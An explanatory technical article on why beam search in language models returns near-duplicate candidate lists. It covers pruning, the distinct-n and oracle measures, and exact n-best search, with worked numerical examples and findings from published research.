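# Why beam search returns near-duplicate outputs, and what this means for language model text

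## Beam search, and how to tell whether its outputs differ

Beam search is a way to generate text from a language model, a program that takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next piece. It builds several candidate texts in parallel, from left to right, and keeps only the most probable few after each step. Machine translation systems have relied on it for years, as have programs that summarise news, caption images or transcribe speech. Beam search can return a list of candidates, known as an N-best list, but these are often nearly identical. In dialogue systems, according to *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), the candidates often differ only in punctuation or in small changes of word form.

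### The probability of a whole text

A language model works in tokens, units that are a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary is the fixed set of tokens it can produce, often tens of thousands of them, and one special token marks the end of the text. Take an input x, such as a sentence to translate, and an output y made of T tokens. The model supplies a probability for the first token given x, then one for the second token given x and the first, and so on to the end. The probability of the whole text is the product:

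P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

A product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, so programs add logarithms instead:

score(y) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log P(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

Beam search scores a prefix, the part of an output generated so far, with the same sum taken over only the prefix's tokens. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an extra token can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, which gives short texts an advantage. Many systems compensate by dividing the score of a finished text of length L by L^α before comparing candidates. The *Beam Search* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives 0.75 as the usual α.

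The most probable complete output is called the mode. In principle, one could find it by scoring every possible text, but there are too many to score. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000²⁰ sequences of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁰, which *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) points out is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens gives 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten tokens.

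### Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling

Greedy decoding is the way around the problem that takes the least computation. It appends the most probable next token to the prefix, uses the model to compute new probabilities, and repeats until it produces the end token or reaches a length limit. But a probable token now can lead to improbable ones later. Dive into Deep Learning has an example with the tokens A, B, C and an end token. Greedy decoding produces A, B, C, end, with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048. Choosing C at the second step, although it is less probable there (0.3 against 0.4), allows the sequence A, C, B, end, with probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054.

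Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several prefixes as it generates. Each partial or finished text it keeps is a hypothesis, and the number it keeps at each step is the beam width, B.

1. Start with the empty prefix.
2. Expand: append every token in the vocabulary to every unfinished hypothesis.
3. Score each extension by adding the log-probability of its new token to the score of the prefix.
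4. Sort the extensions by score.
5. Keep the B best and discard the rest. This is pruning.
6. Go back to step 2, until enough hypotheses end in the end token or the length limit comes.

In the example, a beam that holds both AB (0.20) and AC (0.15) after two steps holds ABC (0.08) and ACB (0.09) one step later, so the continuation of AC now ranks first. Both remaining sequences begin with A, which shows on a small scale how sequences with the same opening can fill the beam. With B = 1, beam search is greedy decoding. With B = 5 and a vocabulary of 32,000, it compares 160,000 extensions at a typical step, a tiny number compared with 10⁹⁰.

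Beam search is not guaranteed to find the mode, the most probable text. Stahlberg notes that it can even return a less probable text than greedy decoding. This can happen when B other prefixes score higher than the greedy prefix at some step and push it out of the beam, but then lead only to continuations of low probability.

Implementations differ in when they stop, which matters if you want the whole list of outputs and not just the top one. Stahlberg gives pseudocode that ends the search once the best hypothesis in the beam is finished. Scores never rise as hypotheses are extended, so no unfinished hypothesis in the beam can overtake the best one, but the others may still be incomplete. For speech models, *A Generalized Formalism of Auto-Regressive Decoding for Speech Processing* (2026) mentions stopping even earlier, when an end token first appears anywhere among the candidates.

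"Beam search with width 5" does not fully specify what a system did, because versions of beam search treat finished texts differently. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) compares two other versions. In the one that much research assumes, finished texts stay in the beam, where they compete with unfinished ones and can still be dropped, and the search runs until all B texts are finished. Popular libraries such as Hugging Face Transformers instead move finished texts into a separate store, refill the beam with unfinished ones, and stop when the store holds B texts. On XSUM, a set of news summaries, the library version scored 34.4 on ROUGE-L (a measure of overlap with a human-written summary), while the other version scored 33.1, slightly below greedy decoding at 34.3. In translation the two versions scored similarly.

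Instead of searching, sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws the end token, so generating ten candidates takes ten runs. Developers usually adjust the probabilities first. A temperature setting makes them more even or more lopsided, top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus or top-p sampling allows the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total p. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of these methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider beam search a good fit for translation and summarisation, where the length of the output is fairly predictable, and a worse one for open-ended dialogue and stories.

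Beam search cannot keep the same token sequence twice, whereas ten sampling runs can return duplicate strings. *Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) defines beam search so that the B prefixes chosen at each step must all differ, but a difference of one comma is enough to meet that condition.

### Why anyone wants more than one candidate

Many programs show only the top candidate and discard the others. The main reason to keep the others is reranking, which means choosing among finished candidates with a second scoring method, often one that cannot score half a sentence. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, wanted replies specific enough that a model could guess the original message from them. A model can't compute the probability of the message given the reply until the reply is complete,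 so they generated a list with a beam width of 200 and reordered it using that probability, the probability of the reply given the message, and a term for length. On Twitter conversations this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22. Because a reranker can only choose from the candidates on the list, the method depends heavily on the list being sufficiently diverse, as they also observed.

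A list also lets a program offer alternatives, so a translator who dislikes the first version can look at the next. It can also be used to estimate confidence. In speech recognition, Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997) used the list to represent everything the speaker might have said (*Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*). They estimated each transcript's probability from the list, then chose the transcript with the fewest expected word errors. If the list leaves out a whole group of plausible transcripts, those probabilities are wrong. Stahlberg makes the same complaint about translation, where some methods estimate the probability of short word sequences from the list.

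### A list of near-duplicates

Here is an invented example with B = 4. The input is the German sentence "Wir treffen uns vor der Bank", in which "Bank" can mean a bank or a bench.

1. We will meet in front of the bank.
2. We will meet in front of the bank!
3. We shall meet in front of the bank.
4. We are meeting in front of the bank.

These are near-duplicates, meaning distinct strings that differ only in small details and have the same or nearly the same meaning. They are close to worthless as alternatives for a user, and worse as evidence about confidence, because all four contain "bank" and a program that counts them would rate the word as certain.

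Real lists look much like this. Given the message "what is your name", the dialogue model of Li and colleagues gave its three best scores to "I don't know.", "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir." "My name is Robert." was much further down the list.

Complaints about near-duplicate outputs predate neural models. Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, found that 50 random samples produced about 25% more candidate labelings of who did what in a sentence than a list of the 50 best. Huang (2008), in *Forest Reranking*, observed that the 50 best grammatical analyses of a sentence typically differed only in how they combined five or six two-way choices.

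### Counting different words: distinct-n

The most common measure of variety is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of words. Li and colleagues introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2 to compare dialogue systems by their replies across a test set, so a low value meant that a system gave similar replies to different inputs. More relevant here, *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2016) applied the measure to the N-best list for each source sentence.

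If each punctuation mark counts as a word, every line of the invented list has 9 words, and the list has 36. The first line contributes 9 different words, the exclamation mark makes 10, "shall" makes 11, and "are" and "meeting" make 13. Distinct-1 is therefore 13/36, or 0.36. For distinct-2, the first line contributes 8 different two-word sequences, the second adds one, the third two and the fourth three, for a total of 14. Dividing by the same 36 words gives 0.39. Four identical copies of the first line would have scored 0.25 and 0.22, so the list's scores are not far above those for complete repetition.

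Two changes to the list show what the measure misses. In the first, the second line becomes "We will meet in front of the bench.", so the list contains both readings of the German (a reading is one of the meanings that an output could validly have). In the second, the first line stays the same and the others become paraphrases: "Let us get together outside the bank.", "Our meeting point is outside the bank." and "The place to meet is in front of the bank." The three lists compare as follows, ignoring capital letters.

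| Invented list | Words | Different words | Distinct-1 | Different two-word sequences | Distinct-2 | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | 36 | 13 | 0.36 | 14 | 0.39 | 1 |
| With "bench" in one line | 36 | 13 | 0.36 | 15 | 0.42 | 2 |
| Paraphrases | 36 | 20 | 0.56 | 22 | 0.61 | 1 |

Replacing an exclamation mark with a second meaning doesn't change distinct-1. The paraphrases score much higher on both counts but give the reader no new information about the sentence. The most serious weakness of distinct-n is that it depends only on the strings, and different strings can share one meaning. Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they added an older technique for increasing variety to their own. Their outputs then included "I haven't a clue" beside "I don't know", which means the same thing in different words.

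Length is a further problem. Common words recur as a text gets longer, so the total grows faster than the number of different words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, drew texts of various lengths from one fixed distribution of words and watched the score fall sharply with length, although by construction the variety of the source had not changed. Their correction divides the number of different words by the number one would expect from C random draws out of a vocabulary of V equally likely words:

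adjusted distinct = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

They compared both versions with crowdworkers' ratings of ten dialogue systems. The rank correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another, and ten systems are too few for either result to be very reliable. The correction hardly matters for a single short list. With 36 words and the vocabulary of 30,522 from their length tests, the divisor is 35.98 instead of 36, and distinct-1 stays at 0.36. It is safer to compare only lists with the same number of candidates and similar lengths.

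Published distinct-n values also depend on the divisor. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which computes distinct-n over ten sampled outputs per prompt, divides by the total number of n-word sequences instead of the number of words. By that rule, the near-duplicate list has a distinct-2 of 14/32, or 0.44. The paper also reports the adjusted version and Self-BLEU. Self-BLEU also compares wording, by averaging the overlap between pairs of outputs, so a lower value means more variety.

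### Scoring the best candidate: the oracle score

The oracle score measures how good the best candidate in the list is. An evaluator compares every candidate with a reference answer written by a person, using a measure suited to the task, and keeps the highest result. It is called an oracle score because choosing the best candidate this way requires knowing the answer, which a working system does not. Vijayakumar and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper bound on what variety in a list can contribute. Real rerankers usually fall short of this bound, which a perfect reranker would reach.

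A crude measure of quality is the share of the reference's words that a candidate contains, counting the full stop as a word. If the reference is "We will meet in front of the bench.", the best line among the near-duplicates has 8 of the 9 words, so the oracle score is 0.89. The list that includes "bench" scores 1. Getting the meaning wrong lowers the score by 0.11 because the measure gives "bench" no more weight than "of". If the reference is "We will meet in front of the bank.", the near-duplicates score 1 because their first line matches it, and the other three lines don't affect the score. A list can therefore have a high oracle score even if its candidates have no variety.

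Repetition lowers distinct-n as a list grows, but adding candidates can never lower the oracle score, so the oracle score favors longer lists, though perhaps only slightly. When *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices* (2021) repeatedly doubled the beam size from 16 to 128, the oracle score rose slowly, and the number of new two-word sequences did not increase much either.

Vijayakumar and colleagues report both measures and take a rise in both as a sign that a list has become more varied without becoming less correct. This is a reasonable check against gibberish, which would raise distinct-n but not the oracle score. However, both measures can rise without the list covering more meanings. If the reference were "The place to meet is in front of the bank," the paraphrases would beat the near-duplicates on distinct-1, distinct-2 and the oracle score (1 against 7/11, or 0.64),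 even though none of them mentions a bench.

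## How pruning lets one opening fill the whole beam

Beam search does not reserve a place for each opening (the first token or first few tokens of a text) when it prunes. An opening with a moderate lead can therefore take every place in the beam within a few steps, and from then on every text in the beam starts the same way.

### Two readings and six choices of wording

German uses "er" for a man or for a thing whose noun is masculine, such as a table. The English translation of a sentence that begins with "Er" may therefore have to begin with "He" or "It". Suppose a model gives "He" a probability of 0.65 and "It" 0.35. In this example, reading A means the texts that begin with "He", and reading B means those that begin with "It".

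Six choices of wording follow, such as "big" or "large". Each is one token long. In both readings, and whatever came before, the usual wording has a probability of 0.55 and the alternative 0.45. After the sixth choice the text ends, so each reading has 64 possible texts. With a beam width of 4, the first steps go like this:

| Step | Extensions of reading A | Extensions of reading B | Places kept (A, B) |
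|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1, 1 |
| First wording choice | 0.3575, 0.2925 | 0.1925, 0.1575 | 2, 2 |
| Second wording choice | 0.1966, 0.1609, 0.1609, 0.1316 | 0.1059, 0.0866, 0.0866, 0.0709 | 4, 0 |

After the first wording choice, the beam holds two texts for each reading. One step later, it holds only texts with reading A, because even the lowest-scoring extension of reading A, which has the less usual wording both times, scores above the best extension of reading B, which has the usual wording both times.

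Only texts that begin with "He" compete for places in the remaining four steps. The finished list contains the text with the usual wording throughout (0.0180) and three texts that depart from it once (0.0147 each). The model gave "It" more than a third of the probability, but someone reading the list would have no hint that "It" was possible. (An exact list of the four most probable texts would also leave reading B out here, so pruning is not the only cause.)

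### When an opening drops out

An opening drops out at the first step where at least B extensions of other openings score higher than its own best extension. In the example, where B is 4, the fourth-best extension of reading A scored 0.1316 and the best extension of reading B scored 0.1059, so reading B dropped out.

The condition compares the probabilities of individual texts, not the total for each reading. At the second wording choice, the texts of reading B still have a combined probability of 0.35, but it is split among four wordings. The rivals also don't have to differ much from one another. Reading A takes over the beam because it has many wordings, each of which counts as a separate rival. If "He" had only one possible continuation, it would occupy one place, and texts beginning with "It" would fill the other three.

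On the logarithmic scale that the search uses, choosing the alternative wording instead of the usual one lowers the score by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 in natural logarithms. Choosing "It" instead of "He" lowers it by log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, slightly more than three alternative wordings do. Any "He" text with up to three alternative wordings therefore outranks the best "It" text. There are 4 such texts after two choices, 8 after three, 15 after four and 26 after five. A beam of width 8 would lose reading B at the third choice instead of the second, and a beam of width 16 would lose it at the fifth. The number of rivals grows so fast that a wider beam mostly delays the loss, which may partly explain why doubling the beam size brought so few new two-word sequences in *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices*.

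The less likely reading can be pruned even when the split is nearly even. With probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44 for the two openings and a width of 4, reading B is in fourth place after the second wording choice and drops out at the third. The same happens to any opening that starts just below 0.45, because choosing it lowers a sequence's probability more than choosing one alternative wording does.

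In *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO*, Lee, Huh and colleagues (2025) trained models to take an expanded polynomial and recover the simpler polynomials that produce it when one is substituted into the other. The models chose the right number, variable or operator about 90% of the time, but did little better than chance on plus and minus signs. They calculate that choosing a token with probability 0.1 over one with 0.9 lowers a candidate's score about as much as choosing a 0.45 token over a 0.55 one eleven times. Their expressions usually contain fewer than ten signs, so flipping nearly all of them lowers the score less than one such change in structure. As a result, the candidates had the same structure and different signs.

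This is an advantage for this task because the structure is usually right and the search can try different signs. In translation, changing a comma or synonym may lower a candidate's probability only slightly, while changing the interpretation of the source sentence may lower it much more.

### Why a lost opening cannot return

Beam search makes new hypotheses only by adding a token to a hypothesis already in the beam. Once no hypothesis in the beam begins with "It", no later one can, however probable its continuation would have been. The number of different first tokens in the beam can therefore fall but never rise. The same is true of the first two tokens, or the first ten, once the hypotheses are that long.

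*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) illustrates this process with a beam of width 4. One hypothesis has split off early, and the other three share a longer prefix. The next four hypotheses all descend from two of those three, and the program frees the memory used only by the two hypotheses with no descendants.

*Best-k Search Algorithm for Neural Text Generation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a useful opening that beam search found and then discarded. The task was to write a question about a passage, and the human-written question mentioned Intel. Beam search kept openings that asked about the fifth largest city and pruned "Which Oregon city is". When the model completed the discarded opening greedily, the result mentioned Intel. This is one example, chosen to illustrate the problem, but it shows that the model could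 produce the missing content and that pruning removed it.

Li and Jurafsky use the same two pronouns in *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation*. The beam holds "he" and "it", and the search extends them to "he is", "he has", "it is" and "it has". With their made-up scores, the two extensions of "he" rank highest, so the search keeps those and drops both extensions of "it". They call the resulting N-best list "a poor surrogate for the entire search space". Their English–German experiments produced about 2,500 candidates per sentence with a beam width of 200, because the program stored finished texts separately and refilled the beam, but the candidates still shared most of their words.

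### Why the remaining differences come late

The earlier a difference arises, the more rounds of pruning it has to survive. In the worked example, this makes early differences more likely to be lost even when the texts are equally probable. From the fourth wording choice onwards, four "He" texts with one alternative wording each compete for three places. If the search breaks ties at random, each text has a 3/4 chance of surviving each round. An alternative wording at the sixth choice then reaches the finished list with probability 0.75, one at the fifth with 0.56, and one at any of the first four with 0.42.

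The result is a list of texts that share a long prefix and branch near the end. Vijayakumar and colleagues show this in a tree of image captions whose endings vary only a little. They write that most completions "stem from a single highly valued beam", where "beam" means a single hypothesis.

Dialogue models give similar lists. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation*, print the candidates for a line addressed to the joint chief of eight clans. Every one begins "If you want to fight, you must go to the" and continues with the temple, the police station or the palace. For another line, all the candidates begin "I mean, it's not like we're" and end with variations on being together or being friends forever. Li and colleagues selected these examples from longer replies, where they found the lists nearly identical. They suspect that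 the search space for short replies is small enough for ordinary beam search to produce sufficient variety. Longer replies also go through more rounds of pruning.

Late differences can change the meaning, for example from "police station" to "temple". In the earlier example, "Wir treffen uns vor der Bank", the choice between "bank" and "bench" comes in the last word. Such a difference is more likely to survive pruning than one in the first word, if it doesn't lower the score too much.

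Memory use gives a rough measure of how much the hypotheses have in common. A language model stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and hypotheses with the same prefix can share these results. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* compared beam search on OPT-13B with drawing several samples for the same prompt. Samples can share only the results for the prompt, so any additional sharing in beam search comes from overlap in the output.

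| Source of the request lengths | Memory saved by sharing, sampling | Memory saved by sharing, beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (short instructions) | 6.1–9.8% | 37.6–55.2% |
| ShareGPT (conversations with a chatbot) | 16.2–30.5% | 44.3–66.3% |

The gap between the two columns comes from prefixes that the beam hypotheses shared after the prompt. The experimenters built the requests from the lengths of real prompts and answers, so the exact percentages may not apply to a particular task. The percentages also don't measure whether the parts that differed had different meanings.

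Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Beam Search for Large Language Models Using Trie-Based Decoding*, observe that as the text grows, new branches come mainly from "the single dominant path". Their program stores each shared prefix once. When it summarised news articles with a beam width of 15, it needed 1.55 megabytes per token, against 19.95 for a conventional program and 1.41 for greedy decoding. Most of this saving could come from the shared input rather than from similar summaries, because the articles averaged 910 tokens and the conventional program stored each one fifteen times. On programming problems, where the input averaged only 181 tokens, the new program needed 3.31 megabytes against 1.28 for greedy decoding. The comparison with sampling is better evidence that the hypotheses share output.

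### Do the first words decide the rest?

When pruning removes an early alternative, later words may not restore the lost diversity. Vijayakumar and colleagues remark that the initial words tend to have a large effect on how diverse the outputs are, and infer that later words may not add much. They say that both they and Li and colleagues observed this, but give no measurement with the remark.

In their 2015 work on dialogue, Li and colleagues discouraged bland replies by penalising only the first few words. Their intuition was that as a reply grows, the original message has less influence on the next word and the words already produced have more, so the first words largely determine the rest. They also suggested that attention, a mechanism that lets a model look back at particular parts of its input, might reduce this effect. Current language models use attention throughout, so the argument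 may apply to them less strongly.

Pruning decides which openings remain in the beam. The model's dependence on its own earlier words then limits how much the continuations of each opening can vary. This second effect would occur even if the search discarded nothing, because the model would assign the same probabilities after a given opening. If both effects are strong, a beam that has lost all but one opening has lost most of the variety it could have had.

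### How pruning can lose the most probable text

In the first example, pruning removed a reading, but the best text on the list was still the mode. If we change the example slightly, the search misses the mode too. This is called a search error.

Suppose "He" has a probability of 0.88 and the same six wording choices as before. "It" has the remaining 0.12 and only one possible wording, so every token after "It" has a probability of 1. After the first wording choice, the beam holds two "He" texts (0.484 and 0.396) and the "It" text (0.12). After the second, there are four "He" texts, with probabilities of 0.2662, 0.2178, 0.2178 and 0.1782. They fill the beam, so the "It" text is pruned.

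But the "He" texts still have four wording choices to go, and each multiplies their probability by at most 0.55. The most probable of them ends at 0.88 × 0.55⁶, or 0.0244. If the search had kept the "It" text, its probability would have stayed at 0.12, about five times as high. It would have ranked second after the third wording choice and first after the fourth.

A prefix's score covers only the tokens already chosen, so a prefix with one nearly certain continuation can lose its place to prefixes with many uncertain choices ahead. *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023) attributes the high rate of search errors to the local nature of the search, and describes a version that adds to each prefix's score the best score reachable within the next d tokens. In this example, d = 1 would be enough. Looking one token ahead at the second choice lowers the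 weakest "He" text to 0.098, while the "It" text stays at 0.12 and keeps its place. A beam width of 5 would also have kept it.

Missing the mode is not necessarily bad for the user. The model still gives "He" a far higher probability than "It", but spreads that probability over 64 texts. In translation, the mode can be a text that nobody wants. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that between 1.1% and 2.0% of the sentence pairs in two standard training collections were "copies", in which the translation largely repeated the source sentence. Much as with the "It" text, their English–French model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, but after about three tokens each further copied word was almost certain.

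A narrow beam usually discards the copy before it can overtake the real translations, which hides a flaw in the model. A wider beam may keep the copy's opening long enough for the copy to overtake them. The share of copies in the output rose from 2.6% with greedy decoding to 2.9% at width 5 and 3.5% at width 20. Greedy decoding never keeps a second-best first word, so its 2.6% must come from sentences where the copy's opening was already the most probable one. The increase with wider beams is modest but consistent with the example.

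### No reward for being different

The takeover by one opening follows directly from what beam search optimises. In the formulation of Vijayakumar and colleagues, each step chooses the set of B extensions with the largest total score:

maximise score(y₁) + score(y₂) + … + score(y_B), where no two of the y's are identical

Sorting solves this problem exactly, because each text's contribution to the total does not depend on the others in the set. The texts only have to differ as strings, so "He is big" and "He is large" count as two full members.

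At the second wording choice of the first example, the log-probabilities of the four "He" texts add up to −7.31. Replacing the weakest of them with the best "It" text would lower the total to −7.53. Many users would accept this small drop to see the second reading, but the formula has no term that could offset it.

*Determinantal Beam Search* (Meister, Forster and Cotterell, 2021) rewrites the pruning step with a matrix, which shows that ordinary beam search doesn't compare the extensions with each other. The matrix has the probabilities of the extensions on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The determinant of such a matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so choosing the B extensions whose submatrix has the largest determinant is the same as choosing the B most probable. The off-diagonal entries could instead measure how similar two texts are. For two texts with probabilities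 p and q and similarity entry c, the determinant would be pq − c², which gets smaller as the texts become more alike. Ordinary beam search sets c to zero for every pair, however similar, and penalties that keep other openings in the beam work by taking similarity into account.

Near-duplicates would take up less room in the beam if the search could merge them into one hypothesis. Merging would be harmless in the worked example, because the later probabilities are the same after either wording. After the first choice, the beam would hold one "He" hypothesis and one "It" hypothesis, and neither would crowd out the other. Real models rarely allow such merging. *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices* explains that merging two prefixes loses no information only if every continuation gets the same score after both, but a neural model uses the entire text so far, and even a tiny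 change in that text alters the next probabilities. An exact search therefore has to treat "He is big" and "He is large" as separate hypotheses.

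## Why an exact list of the most probable outputs also repeats itself

An exact search, which always returns the B most probable texts, often returns near-duplicates too, so pruning doesn't cause all the repetition. Small changes of wording can be combined, and the number of combinations grows much faster than any list can.

### Fifty analyses from six choices

Huang made this argument about parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. In "I saw him with a mirror", the last three words can belong to "saw" or to "him", so the sentence has two analyses. Each additional independent two-way choice doubles the number of analyses, so five choices give 2⁵ = 32 and six give 2⁶ = 64. A list of 50 analyses can hold every combination of five choices but not of six, and Huang found that real lists of 50 typically held little more than the combinations of five.

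Beam search from left to right had no part in making these lists. The parser stored its analyses in a packed forest, a structure in which they share their common parts, and then listed the best ones. The same count applies to lists of any length:

| Length of the list | Two-way choices whose combinations all fit | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 50 | 5 | 32 |
| 200 | 7 | 128 |
| 1,000 | 9 (one more would need 1,024 places) | 512 |

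Doubling the list makes room for only one more two-way choice, and a long sentence may contain dozens. When Huang doubled the list from 50 analyses to 100, the oracle score, which is the score of the best analysis in the list, rose by only 0.5 percentage points. The reranker's score rose from 91.43 to 91.49. A packed forest one-eighth the size of the 50-best list had an oracle score of 97.8, compared with 96.7 for the list, because it stored shared parts only once.

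The table applies when a few alternatives lower the probability very little and the rest lower it much more. The list then includes every combination of those few choices before it changes any others. If all alternatives lower the probability equally, the list starts with single changes instead, and 50 places could hold the best text and 49 versions of it, each with a different word replaced. Such a list varies more choices, but every candidate is still nearly the same as the best one.

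### The exact list for "He" and "It"

In the earlier example, the text starts with "He" (probability 0.65) or "It" (0.35), followed by six choices between a usual wording (0.55) and an alternative (0.45). There are only 128 possible texts, so we can rank them all. A "He" text with k alternative wordings has probability 0.65 × 0.55⁶⁻ᵏ × 0.45ᵏ. Counting the ways to pick k of the six choices gives 1, 6, 15 and 20 such texts for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

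| Rank | First word | Alternative wordings | Probability of each text | Total probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He | 0 | 0.0180 | 0.018 |
| 2–7 | He | 1 | 0.0147 | 0.106 |
| 8–22 | He | 2 | 0.0120 | 0.287 |
| 23–42 | He | 3 | 0.0099 | 0.484 |
| 43 | It | 0 | 0.0097 | 0.494 |
| 44–58 | He | 4 | 0.0081 | 0.615 |
| 59–64 | It | 1 | 0.0079 | 0.662 |

The best "It" text ranks 43rd, behind 1 + 6 + 15 + 20 = 42 texts that begin with "He". An exact list of the 42 most probable texts therefore omits a reading that has 35% of the probability. Four random draws from the model would include at least one "It" text 82% of the time.

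In this example, beam search of any width B returns the exact list of the B most probable texts, apart from ties, because the later choices have the same probabilities after every prefix. Suppose beam search had pruned a prefix of a text on that list. Then B other prefixes scored higher at that step, and adding the same continuation to each of them would give B complete texts more probable than the original, so the original couldn't have been on the list. Pruning therefore doesn't cause the repetition, which comes entirely from ranking individual strings by probability.

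The omission gets worse in longer texts because they have more wording choices. With ten choices, 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 "He" texts are more probable than the best "It" text. With twenty, the number is 1,351, so even an exact list of the 1,000 most probable texts has none that begins with "It".

Real models also give high probabilities to near-identical texts. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave the language model LLaMA 1 13B a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and calculated the probabilities of possible continuations. At each step the model could choose only among its 40 most probable tokens. Three nearly identical continuations, one of them Fitzgerald's own text, had probabilities of 0.148, 0.143 and 0.067. All other continuations share the remaining 0.642, so at most nine of them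 can be more probable than the least probable of the three. An exact list of the twelve most probable continuations must therefore contain all three.

This passage is an extreme case because the model had memorised it, but any text has many close variants. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10¹² strings lie within two token replacements of a given 50-token text. Nearly all of them are nonsense with almost no probability, but 50 plausible ones are enough to fill a list of 50.

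### How an exact search can find the best n texts

A real model can produce far too many texts to rank in a table. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) extends an earlier method for finding the mode, the single most probable text, so that it finds the n most probable texts.

1. Start with an empty prefix and an empty list.
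2. Extend the prefix one token at a time until it reaches the end token, then back up and try the other tokens.
3. Put each finished text on the list. If the list holds more than n texts, remove the least probable.
4. Once the list is full, abandon any prefix that already scores below every text on it.

Step 4 also discards prefixes, but it can't discard a text that belongs on the list, because adding a token never raises a score. In the example with n = 4, the fourth-best text has a probability of 0.0147. "It" followed by five usual wordings has a probability of 0.0176, so the exact search has to keep extending it. The search can discard this prefix only after the sixth choice lowers its probability to 0.0097. A beam of width 4 discarded "It" four choices earlier and produced an equally good list.

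Finding an exact list takes a lot of computing time. Stahlberg and colleagues measured this by counting how many times the search ran the model, and they stopped each search after a million runs. Within that limit, they could guarantee an exact list of the 100 most probable outputs for about 90% of German–English sentences.

### Translation and grammar correction compared

Stahlberg and colleagues wanted to know how search behaves when an input has many correct outputs, a property of the task that they call intrinsic uncertainty. They compared translation with grammar correction, where a sentence usually has fewer acceptable answers. To measure the difference, they used test sets in which several people had written an answer for the same input:

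u = average edit distance between two references / average length of a reference

Edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. If two people translate a sentence as "We will meet in front of the bank." and "We are meeting in front of the bank.", two of the nine tokens differ (counting the full stop), so u is 2/9, or 0.22. If the translations differed only in that one had "bank" and the other "bench", u would be 0.11, even though the meaning would change more. Like distinct-n, u measures differences in wording and doesn't distinguish a paraphrase from a change in meaning.

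The translation set had two references per sentence, and the two grammar sets had ten and four. Translation had a higher u at every sentence length, and u rose with length in both tasks. Stahlberg and colleagues then trained four translation models and one grammar correction model, all with the same architecture. All five scored below the best systems of the time, but not drastically.

| Measurement | Translation | Grammar correction |
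|---|---|---|
| Quality as the beam widens | Best at width 4, then a sharp fall | Levels off after width 10 |
| Sentences for which beam search misses the mode | Over 20% in every language pair, even at width 500 | None at widths above 10 |
| Sentences for which exact search confirms the mode within 1,000 runs of the model | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Exact list of 100 confirmed within a million runs | About 90% (German–English) | 100% |

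The models also differed in model uncertainty, which is how widely they spread their probability. For grammar correction, the single best text received 40% of the probability on average, while a list of translations covered roughly 20%. With a beam width of 10, the list covered more than half of the probability for about 75% of the sentences in one of the grammar sets. In translation, lists of up to 1,000 texts covered half of the probability for only a tiny fraction of sentences.

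The pattern also holds within each task. Sentences with a higher u had less of their probability in the 100-best list, with rank correlations of −0.53 for English–German translation and −0.51 and −0.23 for the two grammar sets. The correlation between u and greedy decoding's search errors was weaker, between 0.18 and 0.24. Part of the gap may arise because a search error either happens or doesn't, while covered probability can vary continuously. Still, in these results, the number of acceptable answers is more closely related to the spread of probability than to search errors.

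### Missing the mode without losing much

Beam search misses the most probable output in more than a fifth of translations, but the total probability of its 100-best lists is close to the maximum. No list of the same length can have a higher total probability than an exact list. Stahlberg and colleagues found that beam search's lists of 100 came within 0.001 of the exact list's total in every case except Finnish–English translation.

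Both findings can be true if the missed modes are themselves improbable. When a list lacks the mode, replacing its least probable text with the mode would raise the covered probability by the difference between their probabilities. If the mode is missing for over a fifth of sentences and the average loss in covered probability is below 0.001, the missed modes are on average less than 0.005 more probable than the least probable text on the list.

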